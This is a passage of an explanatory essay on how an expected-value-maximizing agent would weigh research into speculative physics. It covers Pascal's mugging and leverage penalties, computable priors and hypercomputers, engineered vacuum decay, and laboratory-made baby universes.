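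This is an absurd way to do physics, and it would make accelerators nearly useless to the diamond agent, which could never believe it had found a googolplex diamonds' worth of resources. A less drastic response is for the physicist to accept the equations but conclude that something will prevent anyone from exploiting them, since the penalty applies to being able to affect a googolplex people.

Yudkowsky partly repairs this by looking at what the agent does instead of what it believes. Suppose the probability of being able to help $N$ people starts at $1/N$, and the agent then sees evidence that is a billion times more likely if the opportunity is real than if it isn't. The probability rises to $10^9/N$, which is still negligible for a huge $N$, but the expected number of people helped rises from one to a billion. The agent therefore responds in proportion to the evidence, regardless of the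 size of the promise.

The leverage penalty has to be combined with the complexity prior. On its own, it makes each possible value of $N$ contribute $N \times 1/N = 1$, and infinitely many such terms add up to infinity. If a scenario with $N$ people takes $b(N)$ bits to describe, the combined sum is

$$\sum_N 2^{-b(N)} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \cdot N = \sum_N 2^{-b(N)} \leq 1$$

The diamond agent's spending would change greatly if it applied a penalty of $1/R$ to any physics that would multiply its endowment by $R$. Suppose a mechanism takes 30 bits to describe, and the evidence is $L$ times likelier if the mechanism is real. The agent's credence in it is then about $2^{-30}L/R$, and $R$ cancels out of the spending formula. With research productivity of 100, the agent spends nothing until $L$ passes about ten million, whether the payoff is a thousand or 10¹²⁰ times its endowment.

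Yudkowsky is not satisfied with the repair. It seems odd to watch the sky split open and then pay the stranger while still insisting that the offer is almost certainly false. He would rather conclude that the original probability was a mistake, because a well-calibrated person should practically never see strong evidence for a claim they gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This rethinking goes beyond ordinary Bayesian updating, and Yudkowsky admits that it isn't fully specified. The counting argument also assumes a finite network of causes, so it doesn't settle what to do about infinite payoffs. Yudkowsky first called the problem semi-open and later changed this to "wide-open".

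### Whether physics could allow unlimited value

Another way to set the credence is to look at physics itself. In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value anyone can create is finite unless present physics is wrong in specific ways. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, the reachable region extends only about 14.5 billion light-years. By one standard bound, that region can store at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits. Matter also eventually decays or disperses too far to be useful.

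Many successful theories have turned out to be false, so these limits might be false too. Sandberg and Manheim accept that they can't refute this objection, but they give two reasons to doubt that it leads to infinite value. First, science mostly accumulates. Newton and Einstein improved the explanation of gravity but didn't do away with it, so even if physics is likely to change, that doesn't show it will change toward infinite resources. Second, past revolutions tended to tighten limits. Relativity allows fewer kinds of motion than classical mechanics, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know or manipulate at small scales.

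The second reason is much better evidence against infinite payoffs than against large finite ones. The revolutions that tightened the limits also led to nuclear energy, and one fusion reaction releases about five million times the energy of a carbon bond. An agent in 1850 that expected new physics only to impose new restrictions would have missed this. But five million is tiny compared with the 10³⁰ endowments in the earlier examples.

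Some readers thought the paper was too confident. In the replies to *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's announcement of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter gave a credence above 0.1% to physics being wrong in a way that allows infinities. That is too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, and it makes the expected value infinite. Another commenter listed routes the paper had left out, including the possibility, raised in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that our universe is a simulation inside a richer one. New universes might also form from ours, as in the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, and people might be able to influence how many do.

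Manheim replied that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, not just wrong somewhere. Someone who accepted the argument for infinite value would also have to stake everything on those few possibilities and neglect the huge finite value that almost certainly exists. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim added that people would have no influence over what a baby universe contained. If they still judged such universes to be good on the whole, the best plan might be to fill our universe with black holes to produce as many baby universes as possible. A simulation would matter only if we live in one and can affect the universe outside it. A commenter objected that some credence in having an influence is enough, even without guaranteed access, and Manheim agreed.

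The exchange does not refute the expected-value argument. An expected-value maximizer would accept that all of its expected value depends on one unlikely possibility, since that is how it is supposed to reason. But Manheim is right that the credence has to be the probability that every condition for the payoff holds. The agent also cannot work out which experiment to run just from a 0.1% chance that physics somehow allows infinities.

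### Computable priors and uncomputable worlds

Hypercomputers raise a separate difficulty, because the complexity prior gives them no credence. A hypercomputer might, for example, solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. No ordinary computer can do this correctly for every program. The complexity prior covers only worlds that an ordinary program can generate, which excludes any world with a working hypercomputer.

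In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens who sell black boxes that answer one halting question per hour. Their free sample passes every test scientists can think of. But the AI in charge of protecting Earth from fraud has a computable prior, so it gives zero probability to the box being genuine and attributes the correct answers to luck.

One possible fix is to widen the prior. A comment on *A potential problem with using Solomonoff induction* suggests adding an operation to the programming language that tests whether an expression converges to a limit, which would be enough to solve the halting problem. Dai argues that the new prior would still give zero probability to a stronger machine, such as one that solves the halting problem for machines with that operation.

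The agent in Dai's story may be less helpless than it looks. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, an email discussion that Dai started in 2009, Yudkowsky argued that the prior doesn't have to assume a computable universe. It can instead be a weighted mixture of all computable ways of making predictions. Suppose one prediction rule takes $b$ bits to state, so that its weight in the mixture is $2^{-b}$. If the rule gives a series of observations the probability $P$, the mixture gives it a probability $M$ of at least $2^{-b}P$, and so

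$$-\log_2 M \leq -\log_2 P + b$$

However long the agent observes, the mixture's total surprise exceeds the rule's by at most $b$ bits. "The box's answers will pass every check" is a short, computable rule, so the agent would soon expect correct answers and could use them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same distinction between treating the programs as descriptions of how the world might be and treating them just as useful predictors, without assuming that any of them is true.

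A comment on *Polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* describes a case that looks harder. The aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits no program can generate. People slowly verify a few. According to the comment, the prior gives the next digit only a 50% chance of being correct, no matter how many digits people have already verified. But "the next check will match the sheet" is also a short, computable rule, so the bound seems to apply here too.

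But good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. Dai describes someone who assigns an event a probability of 1/BB(100) when the payoff is BB(101), where BB(n) is the nth Busy Beaver number. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. The person can't calculate either number but can still tell that the bet is worth taking, while an agent limited to computable probabilities might not be able to tell.

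The gap in the diamond agent's prior matters most before anyone has found a hypercomputer. If none of the agent's hypotheses contains one, it sees no value in looking for one. But the same prior gives some credence to physics that could run an ordinary program for a googolplex steps, since such a machine is computable and takes few bits to describe. The agent might therefore look for an enormous ordinary computer, using much the same experiments it would use to look for a hypercomputer.

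### Estimating the credence for a particular proposal

Breaking a proposal into its requirements can give a better estimate of its credence than picking a number like 10⁻²⁰ directly. The first step is to state the mechanism: what the new physics is, where it occurs, and how it would produce more of what the agent wants. The next is to list everything that must be true for the payoff to be real and usable, assign each requirement a credence that assumes the earlier ones hold, and multiply the credences. The figures below are only illustrative.

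| Requirement | Credence, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| The effect exists | 1 in 1,000 |
| Some machine could create the right conditions | 1 in 10 |
| The effect yields more resources than the machine uses | 1 in 1,000 |
| The agent can collect what it yields | 1 in 10 |
| The agent's goal gives value to what it collects | 1 in 10 |

The product is one in a billion, a million times lower than the credence that the effect exists. The chance that the agent's research finds a real effect doesn't belong in the table, because the spending formula already includes it.

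Sandberg and Manheim reason in this way about settling space forever. They write that several separate properties of physics would need to "conspire" to allow it. The universe's accelerating expansion would have to stop or turn out to be an error, protons would have to be stable, and no other process could eventually break up matter.

The method is easy to misuse because splitting the requirements into ever finer steps can make almost anything look impossible, especially if the assessor forgets that success at one step often makes the next more likely. If several mechanisms could produce the same payoff, the assessor should add their credences without counting any overlap twice. The assessor should also allow for the chance of a mistake in the reasoning itself, which may be greater than one in a billion.

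How much an agent spends on researching unknown physics depends on both its credence and the payoff. With a research productivity of 100 and a payoff of a million endowments, the agent spends about 12% of its endowment on research at a credence of 0.1%, and nothing at a credence of one in a billion. If the payoff is instead 10³⁰ endowments, it spends about 53% even at one in a billion. The claimed payoff therefore needs as much scrutiny as the credence, and a proposal should show how the mechanism would produce 10³⁰ endowments.

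## Vacuum states as a resource

In quantum field theory, every kind of particle is a ripple in a field that fills all of space, and a field can have a nonzero value even where there are no particles. The Higgs field has a nonzero value everywhere, which gives electrons, quarks and several other particles their masses. A vacuum state is a stable or long-lived state of empty space in which each field has a particular value. If other values were also stable or long-lived, space would have several possible vacuum states, each with its own particle masses and forces, and an optimizer might prefer one of the others to ours.

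Each vacuum state also has an energy density, which is the energy in a cubic metre of empty space. On a graph of energy density against a field's value, the vacuum states are the bottoms of valleys separated by hills. Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, worked out what happens to a universe in a valley that isn't the deepest. He compares it to a superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but hasn't started to boil. Small bubbles of vapour form and shrink away until one is large enough to grow, and it turns all the liquid into vapour. In vacuum decay, a bubble of the lower vacuum state forms inside the higher one and spreads in the same way.

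### How large the bubble has to be

Let $s$ be the wall tension, which is the energy in each unit of area of the bubble's wall, and let $e$ be the difference in energy density between the two states. Making the wall takes energy, and converting the interior to the lower state releases it, so a bubble of radius $R$ at rest has the energy

$$E(R) = 4\pi R^2 s - \tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3 e$$

The wall dominates in small bubbles and the interior in large ones. The energy peaks where its slope is zero:

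$$\frac{dE}{dR} = 8\pi R s - 4\pi R^2 e = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{2s}{e}, \qquad E = \frac{16\pi s^3}{3e^2}$$

This is the barrier. A bubble of smaller radius shrinks and one of larger radius grows.

A bubble that appears by quantum tunnelling is larger. Tunnelling lets a field cross a barrier it doesn't have enough energy to climb, but it doesn't create energy. The new bubble must therefore have a total energy of zero, as *Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay* (Coleman and De Luccia, 1980) explains. Setting $E(R) = 0$ gives $R = 3s/e$.

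| Bubble radius | Energy, as a multiple of the barrier |
|---|---|
| $s/e$ | 0.5 |
| $2s/e$ | 1 |
| $3s/e$ | 0 |
| $4s/e$ | −4 |
| $10s/e$ | −175 |

Coleman had reached the same radius by another route. In his calculation time behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the bubble is a four-dimensional ball with the action

$$S(R) = 2\pi^2R^3 s - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2R^4 e$$

The action is stationary at $R = 3s/e$, where it equals $B = 27\pi^2s^4/2e^3$. The chance of decay per unit of volume and time is proportional to $e^{-B/\hbar}$ (here the first $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). Halving the energy difference makes $B$ eight times larger, and doubling the wall tension makes it sixteen times larger. (These formulas assume that the wall is thin compared with the bubble, which is accurate when the energy difference is small.)

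An agent that wants a bubble could wait for one to appear at radius $3s/e$, which takes no energy but might take an extremely long time. Or it could supply the barrier energy and push a bubble past radius $2s/e$, after which the bubble grows on its own.

### Whether our own vacuum is permanent

The best evidence for a second vacuum state comes from the Higgs field. When its value $h$ is very large, its energy density is approximately $\lambda h^4/4$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. If $\lambda$ is negative, the energy density at large $h$ falls below that of our vacuum.

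The value of $\lambda$ changes with the energy scale at which physicists evaluate it. Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025), in *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, first keep only the largest effects, which gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 12z^2 + 6yz - 3y^2$$

Here $z$ is proportional to $\lambda$, $y$ is proportional to the square of the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field, and $t$ is the logarithm of the squared energy scale. The last term is negative. The top quark is the heaviest known particle and has the strongest coupling to the Higgs field, so this term pulls $\lambda$ down as the scale rises.

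*Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) puts the energy at which $\lambda$ reaches zero near 10¹⁰ GeV, about a million times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. (One GeV is a billion electronvolts.) If the Standard Model holds all the way to the Planck energy, our vacuum is permanent only if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. Otherwise it is metastable, meaning long-lived but not permanent.

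The latest measurements are slightly on the metastable side. Zhang (2026), in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*, cites this year's Particle Data Group value for the top quark's mass, 172.60 ± 0.27 GeV, which is about two standard deviations above the limit when the two uncertainties are combined. The Higgs mass also matters, but it is now known very well. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel*, found 125.13 ± 0.15 GeV, and *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) gives an average of 125.13 ± 0.11 GeV from several experiments.

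Two standard deviations is weak evidence, and physicists also disagree about what the top quark's measured mass means. The limit applies to the pole mass, a particular theoretical definition, but the most precise experiments measure a parameter of the software that simulates collisions. Baer and Barger report that attempts to calibrate one against the other find differences of 0.35 to 0.9 GeV. Some determinations of the pole mass are within about one standard deviation of the limit, while another is 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also concludes that the data can't yet rule out a permanent vacuum.

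If the vacuum is metastable, it should last an extremely long time. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (Steingasser, 2024) gives a lifetime of 10⁹⁸³ years, using slightly older measurements, though the exponent could be anywhere from 553 to 2,393. The range is so wide because the decay rate is proportional to $e^{-8\pi^2/3|\lambda|}$. This factor is about 10⁻¹¹⁴³ if $\lambda$ is −0.010 and about 10⁻⁹⁵³ if $\lambda$ is −0.012, so a small change in $\lambda$ shortens the lifetime by a factor of 10¹⁹⁰. Even so, the top quark's measured mass is far below 177.7 GeV, the limit Zhang quotes above which the vacuum would no longer count as metastable, so an agent has no need to hurry because of spontaneous decay.

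All of this extrapolates the Standard Model to energies far beyond any experiment, and new particles that interact with the Higgs field could change the answer. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The 20 who replied gave an average of 45.6%. Seven gave 70–95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, often because they doubted the Standard Model at such energies. The other six gave 50%, and many of them explained that they meant "unknowable".

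### What a lower cosmological constant would provide

The energy density of our vacuum acts as a cosmological constant, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind and Stanford, argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Brown* that humanity's distant descendants will want to lower this constant. The acceleration carries galaxies out of reach and leaves a finite supply of free energy, the energy that can do useful work. Physicists call the state in which that supply has run out heat death. If the cosmological constant were zero, Brown says, the supply could be unbounded.

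Brown proposes moving to a different vacuum state. Many theories that extend known physics have a large number of vacuum states, and Brown expects some of them to resemble ours except for a smaller cosmological constant. A future civilization would build something like a particle accelerator, but much more precise, to make a bubble of one of these states. The bubble would have to be big enough not to collapse under its own surface tension. Brown thinks this would be substantially harder than building a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all of a star's light) but consistent with the known laws of physics.

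An optimizer's gain would depend on its goal. The bubble can't expand faster than light, so it never reaches galaxies that light from its starting point couldn't reach. The agent's fastest probes could have reached almost all the matter inside it anyway. An agent that wants diamond therefore gains little, perhaps some material that would otherwise have drifted away before it could be used. An agent that wants computation could gain much more. Erasing a bit of information takes energy proportional to the temperature, and an accelerating universe never cools below about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Without the acceleration, the temperature could keep falling, and the agent could do more and more computing per joule. Distant parts of the agent could also stay in contact indefinitely.

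Brown warns that most vacuum states appear hostile to any form of intelligence, so ending up in the wrong one would be dangerous. An attempt could also change the strength of electromagnetism or the nuclear forces, or produce a black hole instead of a bubble. He also worries about governance, and imagines a power plant that works by staying close to the edge of instability. Each owner might accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying everything light could reach from the plant, because the owner would get all of the electricity while sharing the risk with everyone else. Brown thinks that if physics allows this, some government would need the power to prevent it. An optimizer that already controls everything would have no neighbours to stop it, but it would be risking all its resources.

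### Why the bubble is not a source of energy

Converting space to a lower vacuum state releases energy throughout the bubble, which might look like an enormous power supply. Unfortunately, the wall takes all of it. In Coleman's solution, a bubble that starts with radius $R_0 = 3s/e$ grows so that $\sqrt{1-v^2} = R_0/R$, where $v$ is the speed of the wall as a fraction of the speed of light. By the usual formula of relativity, the energy of the moving wall is

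$$\frac{4\pi R^2 s}{\sqrt{1-v^2}} = \frac{4\pi R^3 s}{R_0} = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3 e$$

This equals the energy released inside. The wall carries it away at almost the speed of light and leaves empty space in its new state.

The speed also makes the bubble impossible to contain. Brown says that a bubble wouldn't stay in a box in the laboratory, and that anyone outside it would soon be inside. Coleman adds that there would be essentially no warning, because the light from the bubble's formation arrives only just before the wall does.

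It isn't clear that anything would survive the wall's arrival. Coleman left open what happens when a wall meets a particle. Suppose a bubble lowers the cosmological constant from its present value to zero and changes nothing else. This releases only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre, but by the time the bubble has a radius of a million light-years, each square metre of wall carries about 1.7 trillion joules, as much as 400 tonnes of TNT. If the field in the wall barely interacts with ordinary matter, the wall might pass through a star with little effect. If it interacts strongly, the wall could destroy the agent's galaxies, even though the space behind it is exactly what the agent wanted.

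### What could be inside

The interior could be useless in two ways. First, the particles and forces could be different, which might leave the diamond agent without carbon. Coleman and De Luccia say that chemistry as we know it would be impossible after our vacuum decayed.

Second, the interior could collapse. Coleman and De Luccia showed that if the new state has a negative energy density, the space inside expands for a while, then collapses under its own gravity. If the energy density is −1 GeV⁴ (in particle physicists' units, about −2 × 10³⁷ joules per cubic metre), this takes microseconds. They regretted losing the comfort of thinking that the new state might in time support some structures capable of joy, even if not life as we know it. If the new state has an energy density of zero, the interior doesn't collapse in this way.

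Our vacuum's energy density is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre above zero, so the agent's target range is very narrow. If the energy densities of the possible vacuum states were spread evenly between −1 and +1 GeV⁴, only about one state in 10⁴⁷ would fall between zero and our value. A theory with enough vacuum states might still have some in that range, as Brown expects. But the agent also needs one that it can reach from our vacuum and whose particles and forces are similar enough to ours to be useful.

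A slight overshoot below zero might be tolerable. If the new state were as far below zero as ours is above it, the interior would last about 50 billion years, which is plenty of time to make diamond but worse than leaving the cosmological constant alone. The lower state suggested by the Higgs measurements has an energy density so far below zero that its interior would collapse almost instantly. The evidence that our vacuum is metastable therefore suggests a way the optimizer could lose everything, but provides very little information about whether a useful vacuum state exists.

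### How much energy it takes to make one

Brown thinks the energy needed would be much less than the energy in the mass of a human body. The hard part would be concentrating it into a tiny bubble of exactly the right shape. Whether his estimate is right depends on which bubble the agent wants.

For example, if a field has a typical energy $M$ of 10¹⁰ GeV, a wall tension of $M^3$ and an energy difference of $M^4/10$, the barrier is about 2,700 joules, less than the energy in a gram of sugar. The barrier radius is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, two billion times smaller than a proton. These values fit Brown's description well, but the energy difference is so large that the vacuum energy of the interior would be far below zero and the interior would collapse.

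A bubble that doesn't collapse can have an energy difference $e$ of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre, and the barrier energy is proportional to $s^3/e^2$, where $s$ is the wall tension. For the barrier energy to stay within the mass-energy of a 70-kilogram person, about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules, the wall tension has to be below about half a joule per square metre, only six or seven times the surface tension of water. The barrier radius would be nearly two million kilometres, although the bubble could start much smaller if its wall were moving outward fast enough to reach that radius.

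A tension this low suggests a field with a typical energy of about 50 electronvolts, far less than particle physicists usually study. By Carroll's argument about everyday physics, an unknown field this light could have escaped notice only if it hardly interacts with ordinary matter, in which case the agent might have no way to shape it into a bubble. An agent with the resources of many galaxies could make bubbles with a higher tension, but even turning a trillion suns entirely into energy would supply only enough for a field of about 1.5 million electronvolts, still well below the energies of present colliders. Most bubbles that take little energy to make would destroy everything.

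(Gravity adds a further complication. Coleman and De Luccia found that when a vacuum with zero energy density decays to a slightly lower one, gravity distorts the space inside the bubble and reduces its volume relative to its surface. If the energy difference is small enough, no bubble of any size can have zero energy, and the decay can't happen at all.)

### Why smashing particles together is a poor method

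Coleman ended his paper by asking how often a collision between two very energetic particles would produce a bubble. *Induced Vacuum Decay* (1979) calculated the simplest related case, which is how the presence of a particle adds to the chance of decay. A collision can in principle easily have enough total energy to make a bubble, but it is thought to be a very inefficient way to make one because the energy comes in the wrong form.

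A bubble is a smooth, coordinated change in a field over a region much wider than the wavelengths of the colliding particles. In the illustration with the 10¹⁰ GeV field, the barrier energy is about 1,700 times $M$, so the bubble corresponds to roughly 1,700 coordinated particles of energy $M$. Two colliding particles would have to produce this arrangement instead of the usual spray of fragments. If each extra particle reduced the chance by a factor of ten, the chance per collision would be around 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. Raising the energy doesn't help much, because more energetic particles have shorter wavelengths. At the barrier energy, their wavelength would be thousands of times smaller than the bubble.

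This is evidence that ordinary colliders are safe, and natural collisions are further evidence. It also means the optimizer would hardly improve its chance of success by building more accelerators of the usual kind. Instead, it would have to learn to control a field over the whole region of the bubble, which is the engineering problem Brown describes.

Physicists disagree about whether any technology could trigger vacuum decay. Stone and colleagues asked their 20 respondents to suppose that the vacuum is metastable and to estimate the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven said 0%. Some of them thought decay would already have happened naturally if it were possible, and others thought the necessary energy was too high or that an experiment could affect the field only locally. Five said 90–100%, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization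 could do anything the laws of physics allow, perhaps with accelerators the size of the Sun or with artificial black holes. The split is more informative than the reported average of 18.8%, which is inconsistent with these answers, since five answers of at least 90% would alone bring the average of 20 people to at least 22.5%. The respondents were also a small share of the 105 physicists invited, and Stone and colleagues speculate that some gave low answers because they feared bad publicity for colliders.

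### What has to be true for the agent to gain

An agent gains from making a bubble only if all of these hold:

- There is a vacuum state with an energy density between zero and ours, and the agent can reach it from our vacuum.
- Its particles and forces allow whatever the agent values.
- The wall tension is low enough for the agent to pay for the bubble, and the agent can control the field well enough to make it.
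- The bubble contains the intended state and not a neighbouring one.
- The agent and its matter survive the passage of the wall.
- The agent can do more inside than it could have done outside.

The research described earlier could fail and leave most of the endowment intact, but a bubble in the wrong state leaves nothing. The event that delivers the payoff is physically the same kind of event as the one that destroys everything, and only the new state and its wall make the difference. Suppose the agent is about to trigger a bubble and gives a probability $q$ to all the conditions holding. If it succeeds, it ends up with a total value of $V_1$, and otherwise it loses its whole endowment, $V_0$. Ignoring the cost of the machine, triggering the bubble has a higher expected value than leaving space alone only if

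$$q > \frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

An agent that wants to store as much information as possible might be able to store 100 times as much by cutting the cosmological constant to a hundredth of its value, since the standard bound on storage is inversely proportional to it. It should try this only if $q$ is above 1%. The diamond agent would gain so little extra matter that it would need $q$ to be close to 1. An agent with unbounded utility that expects unlimited computation from a cosmological constant of exactly zero would accept any $q$ above zero. Infinite payoffs caused the same problem earlier, but here the agent could lose everything in a single attempt.

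## Baby universes and hypercomputers

A bubble of lower-energy vacuum spreads through the agent's own space and could destroy everything in it. A baby universe is a new region of space that grows and disconnects from the one where it was made. It would come from the opposite kind of bubble, whose interior starts with a much higher energy density than the space outside and grows without displacing anything around it.

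### How a universe could grow inside a black hole

Physicists call a vacuum state a false vacuum if a state of lower energy exists. Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains why a false vacuum would expand so violently. Imagine a chamber full of it, with a piston at one end. The energy density stays at $\rho c^2$ when the chamber gets bigger, so pulling the piston out adds energy, which has to come from whoever is pulling. The false vacuum must therefore be pulling the piston inward, which means that its pressure is negative, $p = -\rho c^2$. In general relativity pressure also produces gravity, and the rate at which gravity slows an expanding region is proportional to

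$$\rho + \frac{3p}{c^2} = \rho - 3\rho = -2\rho$$

The minus sign means that gravity speeds up the expansion. A large enough region doubles in size again and again, a process called inflation. Most cosmologists think our own universe went through inflation in its first moments.

Someone inside the region sees it inflate, while someone outside sees a region of negative pressure, which should shrink. Both are right, because the region creates new space instead of taking over the space around it. If we picture space as a flat sheet, the false vacuum is a small blister that swells into a balloon while the rest of the sheet stays as it was. The neck joining them then closes, and the balloon becomes a separate universe. To someone on the sheet, it looks like a small black hole.

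To inflate, the region has to be larger than about $c/H$, where $H$ is its expansion rate. Its mass is then at least

$$M = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\rho\left(\frac{c}{H}\right)^3 = \frac{c^3}{2GH}$$

This comes to about 56 kilograms for a false vacuum with a typical energy of 10¹⁴ GeV, the value Guth uses. Guth's rougher figure is 10 kilograms, in a region about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres across, while Linde's *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* gives about a hundred kilograms. All the matter in the new universe would come from the energy of the false vacuum, which increases as the region grows. Energy is still conserved, because the negative energy of gravity balances this increase.

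An agent that controlled galaxies could easily spare 10 kilograms. The difficulty is reaching the required density, which Guth puts at 10⁷⁴ to 10⁷⁵ grams per cubic centimetre, at least 10⁵⁹ times that of an atomic nucleus.

### Why the bubble needs a singularity

Even an agent that could reach such densities would face a second obstacle. A false-vacuum bubble that starts small and light grows to a maximum size and then collapses. To become a universe, it has to grow past a critical size. *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (Farhi and Guth, 1987) proves that any spherical bubble that grows past this size must have come from an initial singularity, a place where the known laws of physics break down, usually because the curvature of space and time becomes infinite.

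The proof uses a theorem of Roger Penrose, better known from the study of black holes, that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. With time reversed, the theorem implies that a region expanding fast enough must have begun in one. Our universe may have begun that way, but no initial singularities seem to be available now for an agent to use.

The proof leaves two gaps. Farhi and Guth couldn't extend it to bubbles that aren't spherical, though Guth suspects this reflects their own limitations. The proof also assumes that the energy density and pressure of matter never add up to less than zero. Quantum theory allows exceptions, but perhaps not over a large enough region.

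### Tunnelling past the obstacle

Penrose's theorem applies only to classical physics, so quantum tunnelling might avoid it. Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven worked out this possibility in 1990. The agent would make a bubble below the critical mass, which needs no singularity. The bubble would normally expand, stop and collapse, but it might instead tunnel to a larger size and keep growing. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski calculated the probability of tunnelling by a different method in the same year and got the same answer.

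Guth estimates the chance at about $e^{-I}$, where $I$ is roughly $c^5/\hbar GH^2$. The table below gives illustrative figures from this formula and the one for mass, for false vacuums of different energies.

| Typical energy of the false vacuum | Mass needed | Chance of tunnelling is 1 in $10^x$, with $x$ about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GeV | 9 Earths | 10⁶⁷ |
| 10¹⁴ GeV | 56 kg | 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹⁷ GeV | 0.06 g | 11 million |
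| 10¹⁸ GeV | 0.0006 g | 1,100 |

Repeated attempts barely help in any of these cases. An agent that could make 10⁵⁰ attempts would need a false vacuum of about 2 × 10¹⁸ GeV, roughly a sixth of the Planck energy, to expect one success. At that energy, the approximations behind the formula are hard to trust. Guth similarly considers tunnelling hopeless at 10¹⁴ GeV but perhaps possible near the Planck energy.

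This kind of tunnelling may not be possible. Farhi, Guth and Guven could not find an ordinary geometry connecting the small bubble to the large one, and had to use a generalized object they called a pseudomanifold. Guth still thinks tunnelling is allowed, because physicists know of no conservation law that would forbid it.

*Three Impossible Theories* (Susskind, 2021) suggests that the second law of thermodynamics might nearly forbid such tunnelling. Suppose Alice falls asleep, and Bob surrounds her with a shell of matter that forms a black hole. If tunnelling occurs, she wakes up in an inflating region with a much closer horizon. The region she could observe before had an entropy of about 10¹²⁰, and the new one has far less. The chance of such a drop should be about $e^{-(S_A - S_B)}$, where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the entropies before and after. This is far smaller than the chance in the 1990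 calculations, which doesn't depend on $S_A$. Susskind's argument assumes that everything inside a cosmological horizon behaves as an isolated quantum system with finite entropy, which he calls a conjecture. He is less sure that the conjecture applies to someone who falls into a black hole.

However, Céspedes, de Alwis and colleagues calculated in *Quantum Transitions, Detailed Balance, Black Holes and Nothingness* (2023) that empty flat space can tunnel to a vacuum of higher energy. They attribute their disagreement with earlier calculations to the choice between treating flat space as a single quantum state and treating it as a mixture of many. The disagreement matters to the agent because it affects whether better engineering could ever be enough.

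### Making the first bubble

The small bubble is also hard to make and keep. Linde points out that the only known way to make one is to heat a region until it changes into the false vacuum. In realistic models, the hot matter then has much more energy than the false vacuum itself, so the bubble doesn't behave like the empty ones in the calculations.

A bubble that did form would have little time to tunnel before it collapsed, and it would probably also lose its shape. Aguirre and Johnson, in *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, found that small dents in an expanding bubble grow, and that a bubble that starts small enough becomes badly misshapen before it can tunnel. Nobody knows whether a misshapen bubble can tunnel.

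A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, might be a better starting point. Many theories that unify the forces predict monopoles. In *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006) model one as a magnetically charged ball of false vacuum, which can be stable. In one of their examples, a monopole with a mass of 0.58 (in the units of their model) stays small, and one with a mass of 0.64 inflates. An agent could therefore make a stable monopole inflate by adding about 10% to its mass, for instance by letting a shell of energy collapse onto it. Monopoles of intermediate mass could inflate by tunnelling, with a reasonable chance if the energy is near the Planck scale.

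The monopole proposal is consistent with Farhi and Guth's result. There is still a singularity in the past of the inflating region, but it forms inside the black hole, in the experimenter's future, so the experimenter doesn't need to start with one. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the solution passes through an inner horizon, which may be unstable. Nobody has detected a monopole, and *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) lists the lack of a suitable seed as a significant obstacle. It adds that accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the required energy, but only if certain predictions of string theory are true and gravity is unusually strong at short distances.

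### What the maker could get or influence

If the agent did make a universe, it would get nothing back from it. Linde explains that taking energy out would violate energy conservation. Travelling there is also impossible, because the new universe is microscopic and extremely dense at first and then disconnects. The best practical use he suggests is a "universal trash compactor". An outside observer would see only a black hole, which would evaporate by Hawking radiation, the faint heat that quantum theory predicts all black holes give off. A 10-kilogram black hole would last less than a trillionth of a second and release about as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT, which is just the energy the agent put in.

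The agent couldn't shape the contents directly either. Inflation stretches any mark left on the new universe so much that, according to Linde, its inhabitants would live in the corner of a single letter of a message for billions of billions of years. Manheim assumed that people would have no influence over a baby universe, but Linde found one possible exception. If physics allows many vacuum states, the maker might choose the temperature, pressure and surrounding fields so that the new universe ends up in a particular state, which would fix its particle masses and forces. A diamond agent could try to choose a state in which carbon exists and stars make a lot of it.

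An agent would seem to need different energies to create a universe and to influence its properties. According to Linde, inflation that starts at a high enough energy never stops everywhere, and it produces regions in every possible vacuum state, so the agent's choice of state would hardly matter. At lower energies the choice would last, but creation is much less likely. Linde estimates that the chance is negligible unless the temperature is close to the Planck scale and the particles involved are extremely heavy or interact strongly.

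### When a disconnected universe is worth making

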